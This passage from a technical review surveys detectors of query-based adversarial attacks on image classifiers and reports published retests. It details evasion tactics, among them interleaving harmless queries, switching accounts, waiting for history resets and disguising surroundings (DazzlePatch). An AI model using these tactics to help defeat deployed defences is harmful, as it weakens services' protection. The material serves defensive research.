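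The drop in the hit rate is harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, it fell to 60 per cent without the network, compared with 89 per cent for the full detector in the main test. The network only examines graphs that the outlier test has already flagged, so it should be able to dismiss a false alarm but not to find an attacker that the test missed. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of information about graph structure, but that does not explain how removing the network could lower the hit rate.

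Neither change tests the sum itself. A direct test would keep the floor, the minimum size and the network, but replace the sum with the average similarity or a count of links. A count might do nearly as well, because large attack graphs differ from ordinary ones mainly in how many links they have. Nayan and colleagues found weak evidence for this. On one set of conversations, a fixed threshold on the sum wrongly flagged 49.6 per cent of ordinary prompts. Also requiring at least ten linked prompts cut this to 9.5 per cent, and the detector still caught every malicious prompt.

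The comparison with PIHA therefore supports using many queries together, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the sum rather than from the floor, the minimum size or the rule for flagged graphs. Li and colleagues also chose the minimum size and the number of graphs in memory by testing HopSkipJump on the same four datasets, so these settings may work less well elsewhere.

### Attacks that finish too soon

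Feng and colleagues built OARS to get past per-query rules. Its failure here shows that finding a safe spacing is not enough to get past a detector that uses the whole graph. This result does not show how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about the floor, the minimum size and the outlier test. Such an attacker might try to keep each graph small, or disguise the queries so heavily that they no longer link.

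Some attacks escaped detection without any such plan. Square with OARS succeeded on 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and QEBA on 18 per cent, the two highest rates in the test. Li and colleagues explain that these attacks can finish within ten queries on some pictures. The detector does not evaluate graphs that small, so it cannot catch them.

Lowering the minimum graph size would allow earlier alarms, but small graphs give the neural network little structure to use. When Li and colleagues varied the minimum, precision rose with graph size, but too high a minimum missed small attack graphs. They chose 15 as the best compromise. A defender could also run PIHA's closest-match rule to cover the first 15 queries. This would add little protection against OARS, since Square with OARS beat PIHA on 99 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures.

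Short attacks may also be more common than these results suggest. Ali and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues tested only ℓ2 versions of every attack except NES. Under an ℓ∞ limit, at least half of Square's successful attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 would end before query provenance analysis could evaluate them.

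## Looking at how queries change instead of how alike they are

Closest-match rules and query provenance analysis both depend on how similar two pictures are. GWAD (Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection) instead uses the direction in which each query differs from the one before it. Jeonghwan Park, Niall McLaughlin and Ihsen Alouani presented it in *Mind the Gap* at the 2025 computer-vision conference CVPR.

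Most attackers use most of their queries to estimate gradients, and they generate the noise in those queries with a fixed procedure. HopSkipJump, for example, uses 96 per cent of its queries for gradient estimation. If the procedure produces a regular pattern of changes between queries, moving the queries further apart may not remove it.

### The angle between two changes

Take three queries in a row, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The first change is $\delta_1 = x_2 - x_1$ and the second is $\delta_2 = x_3 - x_2$. Delta similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

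$$DS = \frac{\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2}{\|\delta_1\|\,\|\delta_2\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two changes is 1 if the second continues in the direction of the first, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if the second points in the opposite direction.

Suppose an attacker estimates a gradient around a picture $x$ by sending $x + u_1$, $x + u_2$ and $x + u_3$, where each $u$ is fresh random noise. The picture cancels out, which leaves $\delta_1 = u_2 - u_1$ and $\delta_2 = u_3 - u_2$. With thousands of values per picture, the noise patterns are nearly perpendicular and have nearly the same length $r$. Chen and colleagues, who designed HopSkipJump, draw their noise from the surface of a sphere, so its length is exactly the same every time. The products of different patterns are close to zero, and only $-u_2 \cdot u_2 = -r^2$ remains:

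$$DS \approx \frac{-r^2}{\sqrt{2}\,r \times \sqrt{2}\,r} = -0.5$$

The three queries form an equilateral triangle, so a path along two of its sides turns 120 degrees at the corner. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005) describe the general effect in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*. As the number of dimensions grows and the number of points stays fixed, the points tend to become equally far from each other.

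NES queries come in pairs, $x + u_1$ and $x - u_1$, then $x + u_2$ and $x - u_2$, so the first change is $-2u_1$ and the second is $u_1 + u_2$. This gives

$$DS \approx \frac{-2r^2}{2r \times \sqrt{2}\,r} \approx -0.707$$

which is an angle of 135 degrees.

The value for NES depends on the order of the queries. The pseudocode by Ilyas and colleagues uses the order above, but their text describes another, with all the added patterns first and then the subtracted ones in reverse. In that order, only the two values around each batch's switch from adding to subtracting are −0.707, and the rest are −0.5. The attacker can reorder the queries without changing the gradient estimate, but the values still cluster at a few points.

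Other parts of an attack produce different values. During HopSkipJump's binary search, all the blends lie on a straight line, so each change either continues in the same direction, giving 1, or reverses, giving −1.

### Ordinary pictures also average about −0.5

Any three queries form a triangle, and delta similarity is minus the cosine of the angle at the middle query. If pictures arrive in random order, each of the three is equally likely to be the middle query. The cosines of a triangle's three angles add up to more than 1 and at most 1.5. The expected delta similarity of shuffled pictures is therefore between −0.33 and −0.5, whatever the pictures show.

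Park and colleagues measured an average of −0.494 for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, almost the same as HopSkipJump's, so an average near −0.5 doesn't indicate an attack. HopSkipJump differs from ordinary pictures in how tightly its values cluster. With 3,072 pixel values per picture, random noise gives a standard deviation of only about 0.01 around −0.5. Photographs vary much more, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a photograph behaves as if it had far fewer independent values.

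The paper gives the variance for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures as 0.148, which would mean a standard deviation of 0.385. The figure is more likely to be the standard deviation, because an average so close to −0.5 requires nearly all the triangles to be close to equilateral. Either way, the values for ordinary pictures are spread at least ten times as widely as those for the attack noise. NES differs from ordinary pictures in both average and spread.

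### From angles to an alarm

A single value of −0.5 is not enough to identify an attack, so GWAD collects the latest 256 values in a histogram. The histogram has 200 bins between −1 and 1, each 0.01 wide, plus one for values of exactly 1. Values from HopSkipJump's noise fall in a few bins around −0.5, while values from ordinary pictures spread across dozens. GWAD rescales the counts and passes them to a small neural network, which classifies the histogram as ordinary or as one of six attacks.

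Park and colleagues trained the network on 1,500 histograms from each attack, using only ten pictures per attack. For the ordinary class, they drew values from four normal distributions instead of using real pictures. These distributions were centred on 0 or −0.5, with two widths for each centre.

Because the picture cancels out of the changes between queries, a network trained on one dataset should work on another, and Park and colleagues found that it did. A network trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 98.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 histograms and 97.3 per cent of ImageNet histograms. A network trained on ImageNet correctly classified only 86.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 histograms, but its errors were in telling attacks apart, and it still recognised every attack as an attack. Simpler classifiers also did fairly well. A nearest-neighbour method correctly classified between 86 and 100 per cent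 of histograms, depending on the attack, which suggests that the histogram contributes more to the accuracy than the choice of classifier.

The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10. The network had not seen QEBA or SurFree in training.

| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 24.0% | 38.1% | 99.98% |
| HopSkipJump | 97.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| NES | 99.96% | 94.7% | 100% |
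| QEBA (unseen) | 96.5% | 96.8% | 100% |
| SurFree (unseen) | 98.8% | 71.0% | 100% |

QEBA is a weak test of detecting unseen attacks because it is a variant of HopSkipJump. SurFree is a better test because it doesn't estimate gradients. The false alarm rate was at most 0.03 per cent on shuffled images from three standard datasets, but much higher on film frames.

These attacks ran until they used up their query budget, so the table does not show whether GWAD would have caught them before they succeeded. Filling the histogram takes 258 queries, while SurFree needs only 167 on average against an undefended CIFAR-10 model. GWAD could raise an alarm earlier if the histogram were already full of older, harmless values, because replacing only some of them with attack values can be enough. But a Square attack that finishes in 11 queries would barely change the histogram.

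A histogram built from fewer queries would allow faster detection. With only 16 queries, GWAD detected 100 per cent of HopSkipJump histograms and 99.4 per cent of those from Sign-Flip, another label-only attack. The longer history mainly helped the network identify the attack, raising its accuracy on HopSkipJump from 91.7 to 100 per cent. But Park and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the shorter version would raise, and 16 values from ordinary queries are more likely to cluster by chance than 256.

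### Why wider spacing does not help

OARS widens the noise and replaces refused queries, but neither adjustment affects delta similarity much. If the attacker makes all the noise ten times as strong, both changes become ten times as long, but the angle between them stays the same. If OARS replaces a refused query with one that uses a new random pattern, the new pattern is also nearly perpendicular to the others.

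Park and colleagues tested this by running NES with OARS on CIFAR-10 at four noise strengths. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is the detection rate.

| Noise setting, $\sigma^2$ | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% / 99.2% | 0% / 90.8% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.005 | 1.5% / 95.8% | 21.0% / 63.2% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.010 | 94.5% / 3.9% | 40.4% / 53.3% | 0% / 100% |
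| 0.050 | 97.5% / 0% | 84.5% / 31.7% | 0% / 100% |

Doubling the setting from 0.005 to 0.010 was enough to get past Blacklight, but GWAD's detection rate did not change. HopSkipJump and QEBA with OARS also failed every time against GWAD, though they succeeded 71 to 98 per cent of the time against the other two detectors. Square with OARS succeeded against GWAD 5 per cent of the time. The paper does not explain these successes, but Square can finish very quickly and was not in the training data.

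The NES test used OARS as configured for Blacklight, so the attack was not designed to evade GWAD. An attacker who knew about delta similarity could try to spread its values out by varying the strength of the noise from query to query. If the middle of three successive noise patterns is twice as long as its neighbours, delta similarity is −0.8, and if it is half as long, −0.2. The attacker knows each pattern's length and can allow for it when estimating the gradient.

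Park and colleagues tried something similar, multiplying the noise by a varying factor of up to 3, and GWAD still detected at least 99.3 per cent of the attacks' histograms. They do not say whether the factor changed with every query. If it changed only between batches, most of the angles would have stayed the same and the test would be weak evidence.

They also shifted the average of the noise by varying amounts, which makes whole pictures brighter or darker. GWAD detected every attack while the shift was limited to 24 per cent of the picture's brightness range. At a limit of 30 per cent, NES succeeded 10 per cent of the time and HopSkipJump 62 per cent. NES therefore mostly stops working before the shift is large enough to hide it from GWAD, but HopSkipJump may be able to avoid detection and still succeed.

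### Mixing in harmless queries

A much easier way to evade GWAD is to send harmless queries, with unrelated pictures, between the attack queries. Park and colleagues tested this themselves. Detection stayed perfect with up to 1.5 harmless queries per attack query and fell to about 80 per cent with 2. With 10, GWAD detected at most 0.12 per cent of the attacks they tried.

In the last of these tests, the attacker sent 10 attack queries for every 100 harmless ones. A run of 10 attack queries contains only 8 sets of three consecutive queries, so about 19 of the 256 values in the histogram come from attack queries alone. The rest involve at least one unrelated picture, and the network no longer detects the pattern.

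Spacing the harmless queries carefully makes it cheaper to hide the attack. If the attacker sends exactly two different harmless pictures after each attack query, any three queries in a row contain only one from the attack. Every delta similarity then comes from three unrelated pictures, just as in ordinary use, and the attack no longer shows up in the histogram. Sign-Opt, a label-only attack, averaged 2,221 queries without harmless ones, so it would need about 6,700 in total with them. At the prices that Feng and colleagues cite, the extra queries would cost between $4 and $7.

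Tripling the number of queries is enough to hide an attack of any length, because the histogram covers only the latest 256 values. Hiding from a running sum, by contrast, gets harder as the attack gets longer.

On a busy service, the attacker may not need to send harmless queries. If GWAD reads all queries in order of arrival, other customers' pictures will fall between the attack queries anyway. The defender could keep a separate histogram for each account, but an attacker can open several accounts.

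### Grouping similar queries first

Park and colleagues responded with GWAD+, which adds a filter in front of GWAD. The filter, called the Screener, removes queries that don't resemble any recent one.

The Screener shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, converts it to greyscale and uses an edge detector to mark the outlines. This gives 1,024 black or white pixels, which take up 128 bytes. It then compares the new outline $e_0$ with each stored outline $e_i$:

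$$\frac{S(e_0 \oplus e_i)}{S(e_0) + S(e_i)} < \theta$$

Here $S$ counts edge pixels, and $e_0 \oplus e_i$ marks the pixels where only one of the two pictures has an edge. The ratio is 0 for identical outlines and 1 for outlines with no edge pixels in common. If it falls below the threshold $\theta$ for any stored picture, the query goes on to GWAD.

In a test with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, the Screener removed all the harmless queries and kept more than 99.5 per cent of the attack queries. With ten harmless queries per attack query, GWAD+ detected four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at rates between 99.2 and 99.95 per cent, while GWAD alone detected almost nothing.

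An attacker can also alternate between two pictures, so that every query resembles a recent one but the changes to the two pictures are interleaved. Park and colleagues extended the Screener to sort similar queries into separate channels and compute delta similarity within each. In a preliminary test with two pictures, the detection rate was above 99 per cent.

Both versions of the filter bring back the similarity comparison that GWAD was meant to avoid. The defender can use delta similarity to judge whether a series of queries looks like an attack, but only after using another method to identify which queries belong to the series. Like the floor in query provenance analysis, the filter can be much more lenient than a closest-match detector because passing it doesn't trigger an alarm. But an attack query that looks unrelated to all the others never reaches the histogram.

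Another limit is the filter's memory, which held only the last 100 queries in the main tests. An attacker whose queries arrive more than 100 apart would leave no matches. Sending enough harmless pictures to create these gaps would bring the Sign-Opt attack to about 224,000 queries, at a cost of $220 to $340, but on a busy service other users' queries could create the gaps instead. Park and colleagues also tested stores of up to 1,000 queries, and detection stayed at about 99 per cent or higher.

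The detector by Lee and colleagues depends on the same kind of grouping. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector tracks the probability that the model gives to the first query's label across the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series are correlated with earlier ones.

Lee and colleagues tested their detector on attacks diluted with many more harmless queries. They inserted the first 50 queries of an attack, in their original order, among 7,000 ordinary pictures, or 140 for each attack query. The detector flagged 98 to 100 per cent of the attack queries. On average, it recognised an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

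The ordinary pictures included 2,000 camera frames, but Lee and colleagues had shuffled them. Shuffling removes any gradual drift in the scores, so the low false positive rate in that test doesn't show how the detector would handle a real camera feed. A separate test on 100 sequences of successive frames produced no false alarms, which better supports their assumption about cameras.

Neither design has been tested against the most obvious combined attack, in which the attacker both dilutes the queries and disguises them from the grouping step. Park and colleagues report OARS results only for GWAD without the Screener, and their dilution tests of GWAD+ used standard attacks. Strong noise could add false edges to a shrunken picture, making two attack queries look unrelated. Ali and colleagues defeated the original GWAD without any disguise, using the ordinary Square attack under an ℓ∞ limit.

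## The 2026 retest: attacks that got past sequence-level detectors

Two sequence-level detectors, query provenance analysis and GWAD, largely stopped the OARS attack in their designers' tests, and AdvQDet, the closest-match detector with a tuned image encoder, stopped it completely. In June 2026, Ali and colleagues published a retest of all three in the Findings track of the computer-vision conference CVPR. OARS mostly failed again, but the Square attack, which is not designed to avoid detection, often succeeded against both sequence-level detectors. A new attack also got past AdvQDet.

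### How the retest worked

Ali and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images protected by GWAD. For query provenance analysis and AdvQDet, they used 200 ImageNet images, each from a different class. Each detector protected a different classifier, and the classifiers labelled all the images correctly before the attacks. The attacker could see the classifier's scores, and any wrong label counted as a success.

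The final picture had to stay within an ℓ∞ limit, whereas the papers on GWAD and query provenance analysis had mostly used ℓ2 limits. Runs on ImageNet were short, with at most 700 queries each. The attacker could also restart by attacking the surviving pictures again from a new random starting point. Restarts imitate a patient attacker who stops, waits for the defender to clear the query history, and tries again.

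An alarm did not end a run. The attacker lost the answer to a flagged query and carried on with the next one.

The table gives the ImageNet results from before Ali and colleagues raised the perturbation budget. "QPA" stands for query provenance analysis, and "flagged" is the share of queries flagged in the first run.

| Attack | QPA: success, one run | QPA: success, five runs | QPA: flagged | AdvQDet: success, one run | AdvQDet: success, five runs | AdvQDet: flagged |
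|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with OARS | 4% | 7% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary Square | 32.5% | 41.5% | 98% | 4.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Square, many squares at once | 59.5% | 67.5% | 17% | 14% | 23% | 99.7% |
| New attack | 34.5% | 54.5% | 3% | 21% | 34.5% | 41% |

With only 200 pictures, a figure such as 32.5 per cent could be off by six or seven percentage points. That is too little to affect the main results, but it matters for some of the smaller differences.

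### Why OARS failed where simpler attacks succeeded

Ali and colleagues say that the original papers on all three detectors reported a 0 per cent success rate for OARS attacks, but only the AdvQDet paper did. *Mind the Gap* and Li and colleagues both report a few successful attacks, so the OARS results in the retest are close to the original ones.

In the third row of the table, the attacker chose in advance to change a large number of squares at once. Query provenance analysis flagged only 17 per cent of the queries, and the attack succeeded on 59.5 per cent of pictures. Square with OARS also changes several squares at once, but the attacker has to work out how many from the detector's refusals. Query provenance analysis refused 92 per cent of those queries, which left little to learn from. Wide spacing therefore does get past query provenance analysis, but trying to learn the spacing from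 its refusals fails. Li and colleagues had expected larger steps to ruin an attack before they could hide it.

Ordinary Square succeeded without special spacing. Query provenance analysis flagged 98.1 per cent of its queries, so a full run of 700 queries got about 13 answers. The detector judges a graph only once the graph contains more than 15 queries, so it was flagging nearly every query it could. About a third of the attacks had probably succeeded before the first alarm, which is plausible because Square can finish quickly under an ℓ∞ limit. Banning the attacker at the first alarm would hardly have changed the result.

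Ordinary Square succeeded against query provenance analysis only 1 per cent of the time under an ℓ2 limit. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to the norm, but the limits also differ greatly in size. They set the ℓ2 limit at 0.5 and then 1.0, at most a fifth of what Square's designers allowed on ImageNet. If these are ordinary ℓ2 distances, the attack might not have succeeded within 700 queries even without a detector. Ali and colleagues don't report an undefended run that would settle this.

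### Why GWAD missed Square

GWAD did worse. With a budget of 0.05, ordinary Square succeeded on 99.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged 0.7 per cent of the queries. With a budget of 0.01, Square succeeded on 63.8 per cent and GWAD flagged 8.7 per cent. Ali and colleagues had filled GWAD's history before each attack began, so the detector could raise an alarm from the start.

Square evaded detection partly because it needs few queries. Wang and colleagues found that it needed an average of only 17 against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 0.05, and 17 new values barely change a histogram of 256. When Ali and colleagues cut the histogram to 16 values, GWAD flagged 36 per cent of the queries, but the answers to the rest were enough for Square to succeed on 99.5 per cent of pictures.

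The choice of norm does not explain GWAD's failure. Its designers limited the ℓ2 norm of the change to 10 per cent of the picture's own ℓ2 norm. With the 0.01 budget, Square succeeded on 63.8 per cent of pictures, and on 63.7 per cent when successes also had to meet that limit.

GWAD had not trained on Square, but this can't be the whole reason, since it had not trained on SurFree either and still detected it. Square's changes probably also look less regular than those of other attacks. Suppose the attacker tries three equal patches in different places, one after another, and GWAD measures the cosine between successive changes:

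- If the attacker undoes both of the first two patches, the cosine is −0.5.
- If they keep the first and undo the second, it is −0.71.
- If they keep the second, it is 0.

Real patches also differ in how much they change the picture, which spreads the values further. Ordinary pictures produce widely spread values too, so the two histograms may look alike. Changing many squares at once would even out the differences between queries, and Ali and colleagues found that GWAD detected that version of the attack better. The retest did not include the obvious fix, adding Square to the training data, or GWAD+, the version that first filters out unrelated queries.

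### Changing what surrounds the target

The new attack, DazzlePatch, is related to query blinding. It changes what surrounds the target in each query, so the feature extractor no longer produces similar features for related queries. Only the final image has to stay within the perturbation budget, so the attacker restores the original surroundings at the end. The image must still get the wrong label after that change.

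The result against query provenance analysis shows a limit of any method that adds up similarities. If the extractor finds no resemblance between two queries, the detector does not link them. A run of 700 such queries forms 700 separate graphs that each score zero, so their total is also zero and does not reveal the attack. Linking queries even when they barely resemble each other would probably not help, since detection got much worse when Li and colleagues tried it.

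The disguise cut the share of flagged queries to 3 per cent, from 17 per cent for the undisguised attack that changed many squares at once. But it also cut the success rate in the first run from 59.5 to 34.5 per cent. The changing surroundings probably disturb the scores the attacker relies on, and some wrong labels disappear when the original surroundings return.

DazzlePatch's disguise helps an attacker mainly if the defender punishes flagged queries. In a full run of 700 queries, query provenance analysis would flag about 120 from the undisguised attack and about 18 from DazzlePatch. A service that bans an account at the first flag would still ban an attacker using DazzlePatch.

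### Better features or better aggregation?

AdvQDet compares each query only with its closest match among past queries, yet the ordinary Square attack succeeded on just nine of 200 pictures (4.5 per cent). All nine successes came on the first query, when the detector had nothing to compare it with, so they were failures of the classifier rather than the detector.

Wang and colleagues had found that Square never succeeded against AdvQDet. They explain that most attacks in their tests began by submitting the unaltered image, which gave the detector something to match later queries against. An attacker who skips that step can try one altered image before the detector has anything to compare it with.

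AdvQDet can flag the second query, while query provenance analysis cannot do so until the sixteenth, so AdvQDet's better result on ordinary Square is not clear evidence that its features are better. Blacklight, whose features are much simpler, also stopped ordinary Square completely in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The attack that changed many squares at once allows a better comparison, because most of its runs continued long after the waiting period. Query provenance analysis flagged 17 per cent of its queries and AdvQDet flagged 99.7 per cent, even though the version used against AdvQDet changed slightly more squares. AdvQDet's tuned encoder still matched pictures that the perceptual hash in query provenance analysis treated as unrelated.

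The next table combines results from two papers to separate the effect of the features from the effect of the rule. Wang and colleagues tested the first two detectors on 100 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 queries each. The last two rows come from the retest. The classifiers also differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Features | Rule | Ordinary Square: success | Square with OARS: success |
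|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight's hashes | closest match | 0% | 83% |
| PIHA's perceptual hash | closest match | 30% | 99% |
| PIHA's perceptual hash | sum over a graph (QPA) | 32.5% | 4% |
| AdvQDet's image encoder | closest match | 4.5% | 0% |

The two middle rows use the same features with different rules. Adding up the similarities cut the success of Square with OARS from 99 to 4 per cent but gave no visible protection against ordinary Square. With the simpler rule, AdvQDet's encoder worked against both attacks. On this evidence, better features matter more than aggregation, although aggregation helps when the features are weak and the attacker depends on learning from refusals.

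*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a randomised label-only attack that Blacklight never detected, so Blacklight's zero for the ordinary Square attack does not show general robustness.

The table omits an obvious combination, AdvQDet's encoder with a sum over a graph. Such a detector might catch queries whose encodings are only moderately similar. Like the encoder, it would also tend to confuse harmless pictures that look alike, such as different speed-limit signs.

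Better features reduced DazzlePatch's success but did not stop the attack. AdvQDet flagged 41 per cent of DazzlePatch's queries in the first run, compared with 3 per cent for query provenance analysis, but the attack still succeeded on 21 per cent of pictures.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

DazzlePatch's highest figure against AdvQDet is 75.5 per cent, but reaching it took 22 runs and two increases in the perturbation budget. Ali and colleagues raised the budget when further restarts stopped helping.

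| Budget | Runs | Pictures newly fooled | Total success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 to 10 | 78 | 39% |
| 0.07 | 11 to 16 | 30 | 54% |
| 0.09 | 17 to 22 | 43 | 75.5% |

Raising the budget added more successes than making extra attempts did. The last five runs at 0.05 each succeeded on one to three new pictures, while the first run at 0.07 succeeded on 14 and the first at 0.09 on 20. Wang and colleagues tested AdvQDet with a budget of 0.05, so 39 per cent is the fairest figure to compare with their claim.

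A budget of 0.09 lets each pixel value change by up to 23 of the 255 brightness levels. Ali and colleagues defend this budget by arguing that earlier research used larger ones and that the objects remain easy to recognise. But a person may recognise a stop sign and still notice that someone has tampered with the picture.

Restarts also helped less than independent attempts would. If the attack had a 21 per cent chance of succeeding on every picture in each run, it would succeed on about 90 per cent of them within ten runs. It succeeded on 39 per cent, so it failed repeatedly on some pictures.

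Some of the success under restarts owed little to evading the detector. The undisguised attack with many squares reached a success rate of 24.5 per cent after ten runs and 49 per cent after all 22, with the same increases in budget. AdvQDet flagged 99.7 per cent of its queries throughout. The attacker therefore got only about two answers in a run of 700 queries, so each restart provided little more than a new opening guess.

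The gap between these figures shows roughly how much the disguise added. It was 7 percentage points in the first run, 14.5 after ten runs and 26.5 after all 22. The first gap could be due to chance, but the later two are too large for that.

AdvQDet also flagged many of DazzlePatch's queries. An attacker whose target picture survived all 22 runs would have sent 15,400 queries, and AdvQDet would have flagged about 8,200 of them. A service that blocked the sender after a few alarms would have ended most of these runs early, unless the attacker could keep switching accounts.

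AdvQDet can also return the earlier answer instead of refusing a flagged query. DazzlePatch uses only the answers to unflagged queries, so the attacker has to know which queries were flagged. This may be easy if the service returns full scores, since an exact copy of an earlier set of probabilities would stand out. A service that returned only labels would reveal less. Ali and colleagues did not test their attack in that setting.

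### Cropping the query at random

Ali and colleagues also tested a defence against their own attack, in which the system crops each incoming picture at random and enlarges the crop to full size. This tends to remove some of the changed surroundings, so the target takes up more of the picture the detector compares.

Random cropping cut DazzlePatch's success against AdvQDet from 75.5 to 49 per cent after 22 runs, and from 39 to 21.5 per cent after ten. The share of queries flagged over all 22 runs rose from 53 to 68 per cent. With cropping, the disguised attack did about as well as the undisguised one had without cropping, which suggests that cropping removed most of the disguise's benefit.

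An attacker can adapt to cropping but needs more queries. When Ali and colleagues allowed about seven times as many queries and adjusted the attack, its success in a single run rose from 11 to 17 per cent, and the share of flagged queries fell to 17 per cent. They do not report how cropping affects the classifier's accuracy or the detector's false alarms. Cropping could worsen both, because a random crop may cut off the object the customer wants identified.

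Other defences reduce what each answer reveals, so they don't depend on linking queries. In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues reported that their defence, Gradient Confusion, lowered the success of four score-based attacks without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. It made classifying a picture take about 15 per cent longer. It also held up against the adaptive attacks they tried, but defences of this kind have a mixed record. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) showed that adaptive attackers can get past even the best earlier defence that alters a model's scores without access to its parameters.

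### Comparing pieces of pictures

The designers of the three detectors do not seem to have published a reply to the retest. However, Lee and colleagues, whose detector also dates from June 2026, anticipated the weakness that DazzlePatch exploits. They warn that an attacker may keep the important region of a picture and change the rest. Their remedy is to measure the distance between two pictures $x$ and $y$ by their most similar pieces:

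$$D(x,y) = \min_{x' \in S_x,\; y' \in S_y} d(x', y')$$

Here $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the sets of all fixed-size pieces of the two pictures, and $d$ is an ordinary distance such as ℓ2. If two queries contain almost the same piece, $D$ is small even if the rest of the two pictures differs.

Comparing every pair of pieces would take too long, so the detector samples pieces at random, 75 for each ImageNet picture. It flagged every query from frequency mixup, an attack that alters a picture's frequencies and that its designers had proposed to evade Blacklight. Lee and colleagues did not test DazzlePatch.

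Two features of their design could cause problems. Harmless pictures can also share pieces, and Lee and colleagues blame overlapping backgrounds for a higher false positive rate on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. New surroundings in every query would also make the scores vary at random, which might hide the relation over time that the detector looks for, even if it had grouped the queries correctly.

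## Linked accounts, limited memory, false alarms and the defender's response

A detector that recognises an attack in a complete history can still miss it if the attacker splits the queries between accounts or spreads them over many days. The detector may also be unusable if it flags too many honest customers.

### Splitting an attack between accounts

In 2019, Chen and colleagues kept a separate query history for each account. They assumed that an attacker must supply something for every new account, such as a credit card, a phone number or a fee. They therefore measured the detector's strength by the number of accounts an attack used up, which was nearly 300 for the Boundary attack.

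In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran six standard attacks against the same detector on CIFAR-10, moving to a new account after each ban.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 98% | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | 100% | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary | 100% | 680 | 14 |
| NES | 100% | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | 100% | 948 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 1,063 | 21 |

These figures include one extra account and about 50 queries for a test the attacker uses to learn whether the service bans accounts and keeps their histories separate. Square itself took only about 17 queries.

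The attackers needed fewer accounts because the attacks had become shorter and some had an easier task, not because the detector had become worse at recognising attacks. They lost an account roughly every 50 queries, which is close to the fastest rate the detector allows. The 2019 tests used targeted, label-only attacks, whereas the 2023 Boundary attack was untargeted and NES received scores. The defender could ban accounts sooner by comparing each query with fewer neighbours, but Feng and colleagues point out that this would sharply increase the false positive rate.

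A query store shared by all users removes the benefit of switching accounts. Blacklight's designers chose one because they expected attackers to control many accounts and internet addresses. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues add in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) that some services may not require an account.

With a shared store, the defender has to find related queries by their content alone. Li and colleagues tested whether query provenance analysis could do this when several attacks ran at once. They mixed the first 200 queries from each of four attacks into ordinary traffic, so that attack queries made up 1 per cent of the total. The detector flagged 97 per cent of the attack queries when all four attacks shared a target picture and 94 per cent when the targets differed. It flagged at most 0.07 per cent of ordinary queries on average.

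The drawback of a shared store is that customers affect each other. Two tourists who photograph the same landmark may send matching pictures. An attacker could also exploit this by running an obvious attack on a popular picture, such as a company logo. Query provenance analysis refuses any query that links to a flagged graph, so honest users who sent the logo might then get no answer.

### Waiting for the history to clear

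Query provenance analysis clears its history every 24 hours, and Blacklight's designers suggest a reset every one or two days. An attacker can send queries until the first refusal, wait for the reset and continue. The earlier answers remain useful because operators usually leave a model unchanged once they have tested it, as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note.

Li and colleagues argue that this would take too long to be practical. Their detector raised its first alarm after 20.2 queries on average, while attacks on undefended models needed 6,721. At 20.2 queries a day, attacking one picture would take 333 days. Ali and colleagues object that the time depends on the attack, and that a patient attacker with a good method could succeed.

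The average is also misleading because more than half of the queries behind it come from attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The same calculation for individual attacks gives very different times.

| Attack and dataset | Queries needed | Queries to first alarm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, MNIST | 49,570 | 20.3 | 2,442 |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 13,237 | 17.7 | 748 |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | 605 | 20.5 | 30 |
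| Square, ImageNet | 346 | 17.8 | 19 |
| SurFree, CelebA-HQ | 191 | 18.2 | 10 |
| SurFree, CIFAR-10 | 167 | 45.2 | 4 |

Across all 24 combinations of attack and dataset, the median is about 115 days, and nine take less than 40. Under the looser ℓ∞ limit, where Square averaged 73 queries against an undefended ResNet-50, the same method gives about four days.

These times do not grow with the number of targets. Unrelated pictures form separate graphs, so an attacker could work on a hundred at once, sending about 18 queries a day for each. The attacker would complete an average Square attack on all of them after about 19 days.

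Blacklight's estimate is also outdated. According to Feng and colleagues, its designers calculated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years with a daily reset. But in tests by Li and colleagues, Blacklight first flagged SurFree on CIFAR-10 after 10.3 queries, and at that rate the attack would take 16 days.

A longer memory would slow these attackers, and storage limits alone do not rule it out. Ali and colleagues cite an estimate by AdvQDet's designers that 100 million stored queries take up about 95 gigabytes. A service with a million queries a day could therefore keep 100 days of history on one ordinary disk. Searching that history is a bigger obstacle, because the detector has to compare each new query with every stored query.

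The defender could instead discard only isolated queries at each reset and keep those that already link to others. Most ordinary queries have no links, so the daily reset would still clear most of the store. An attacker's small, unflagged graph would survive and keep growing, but so would the graphs of honest customers who send similar pictures every day.

### What a stored history can reveal

A longer memory also requires keeping more information about customers' pictures. Chen and colleagues warn that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, which is one of their reasons for not comparing raw pixels. Their detector stores 256 numbers per picture instead of the picture itself. Blacklight stores one-way hashes, which are designed to be impractical to reverse.

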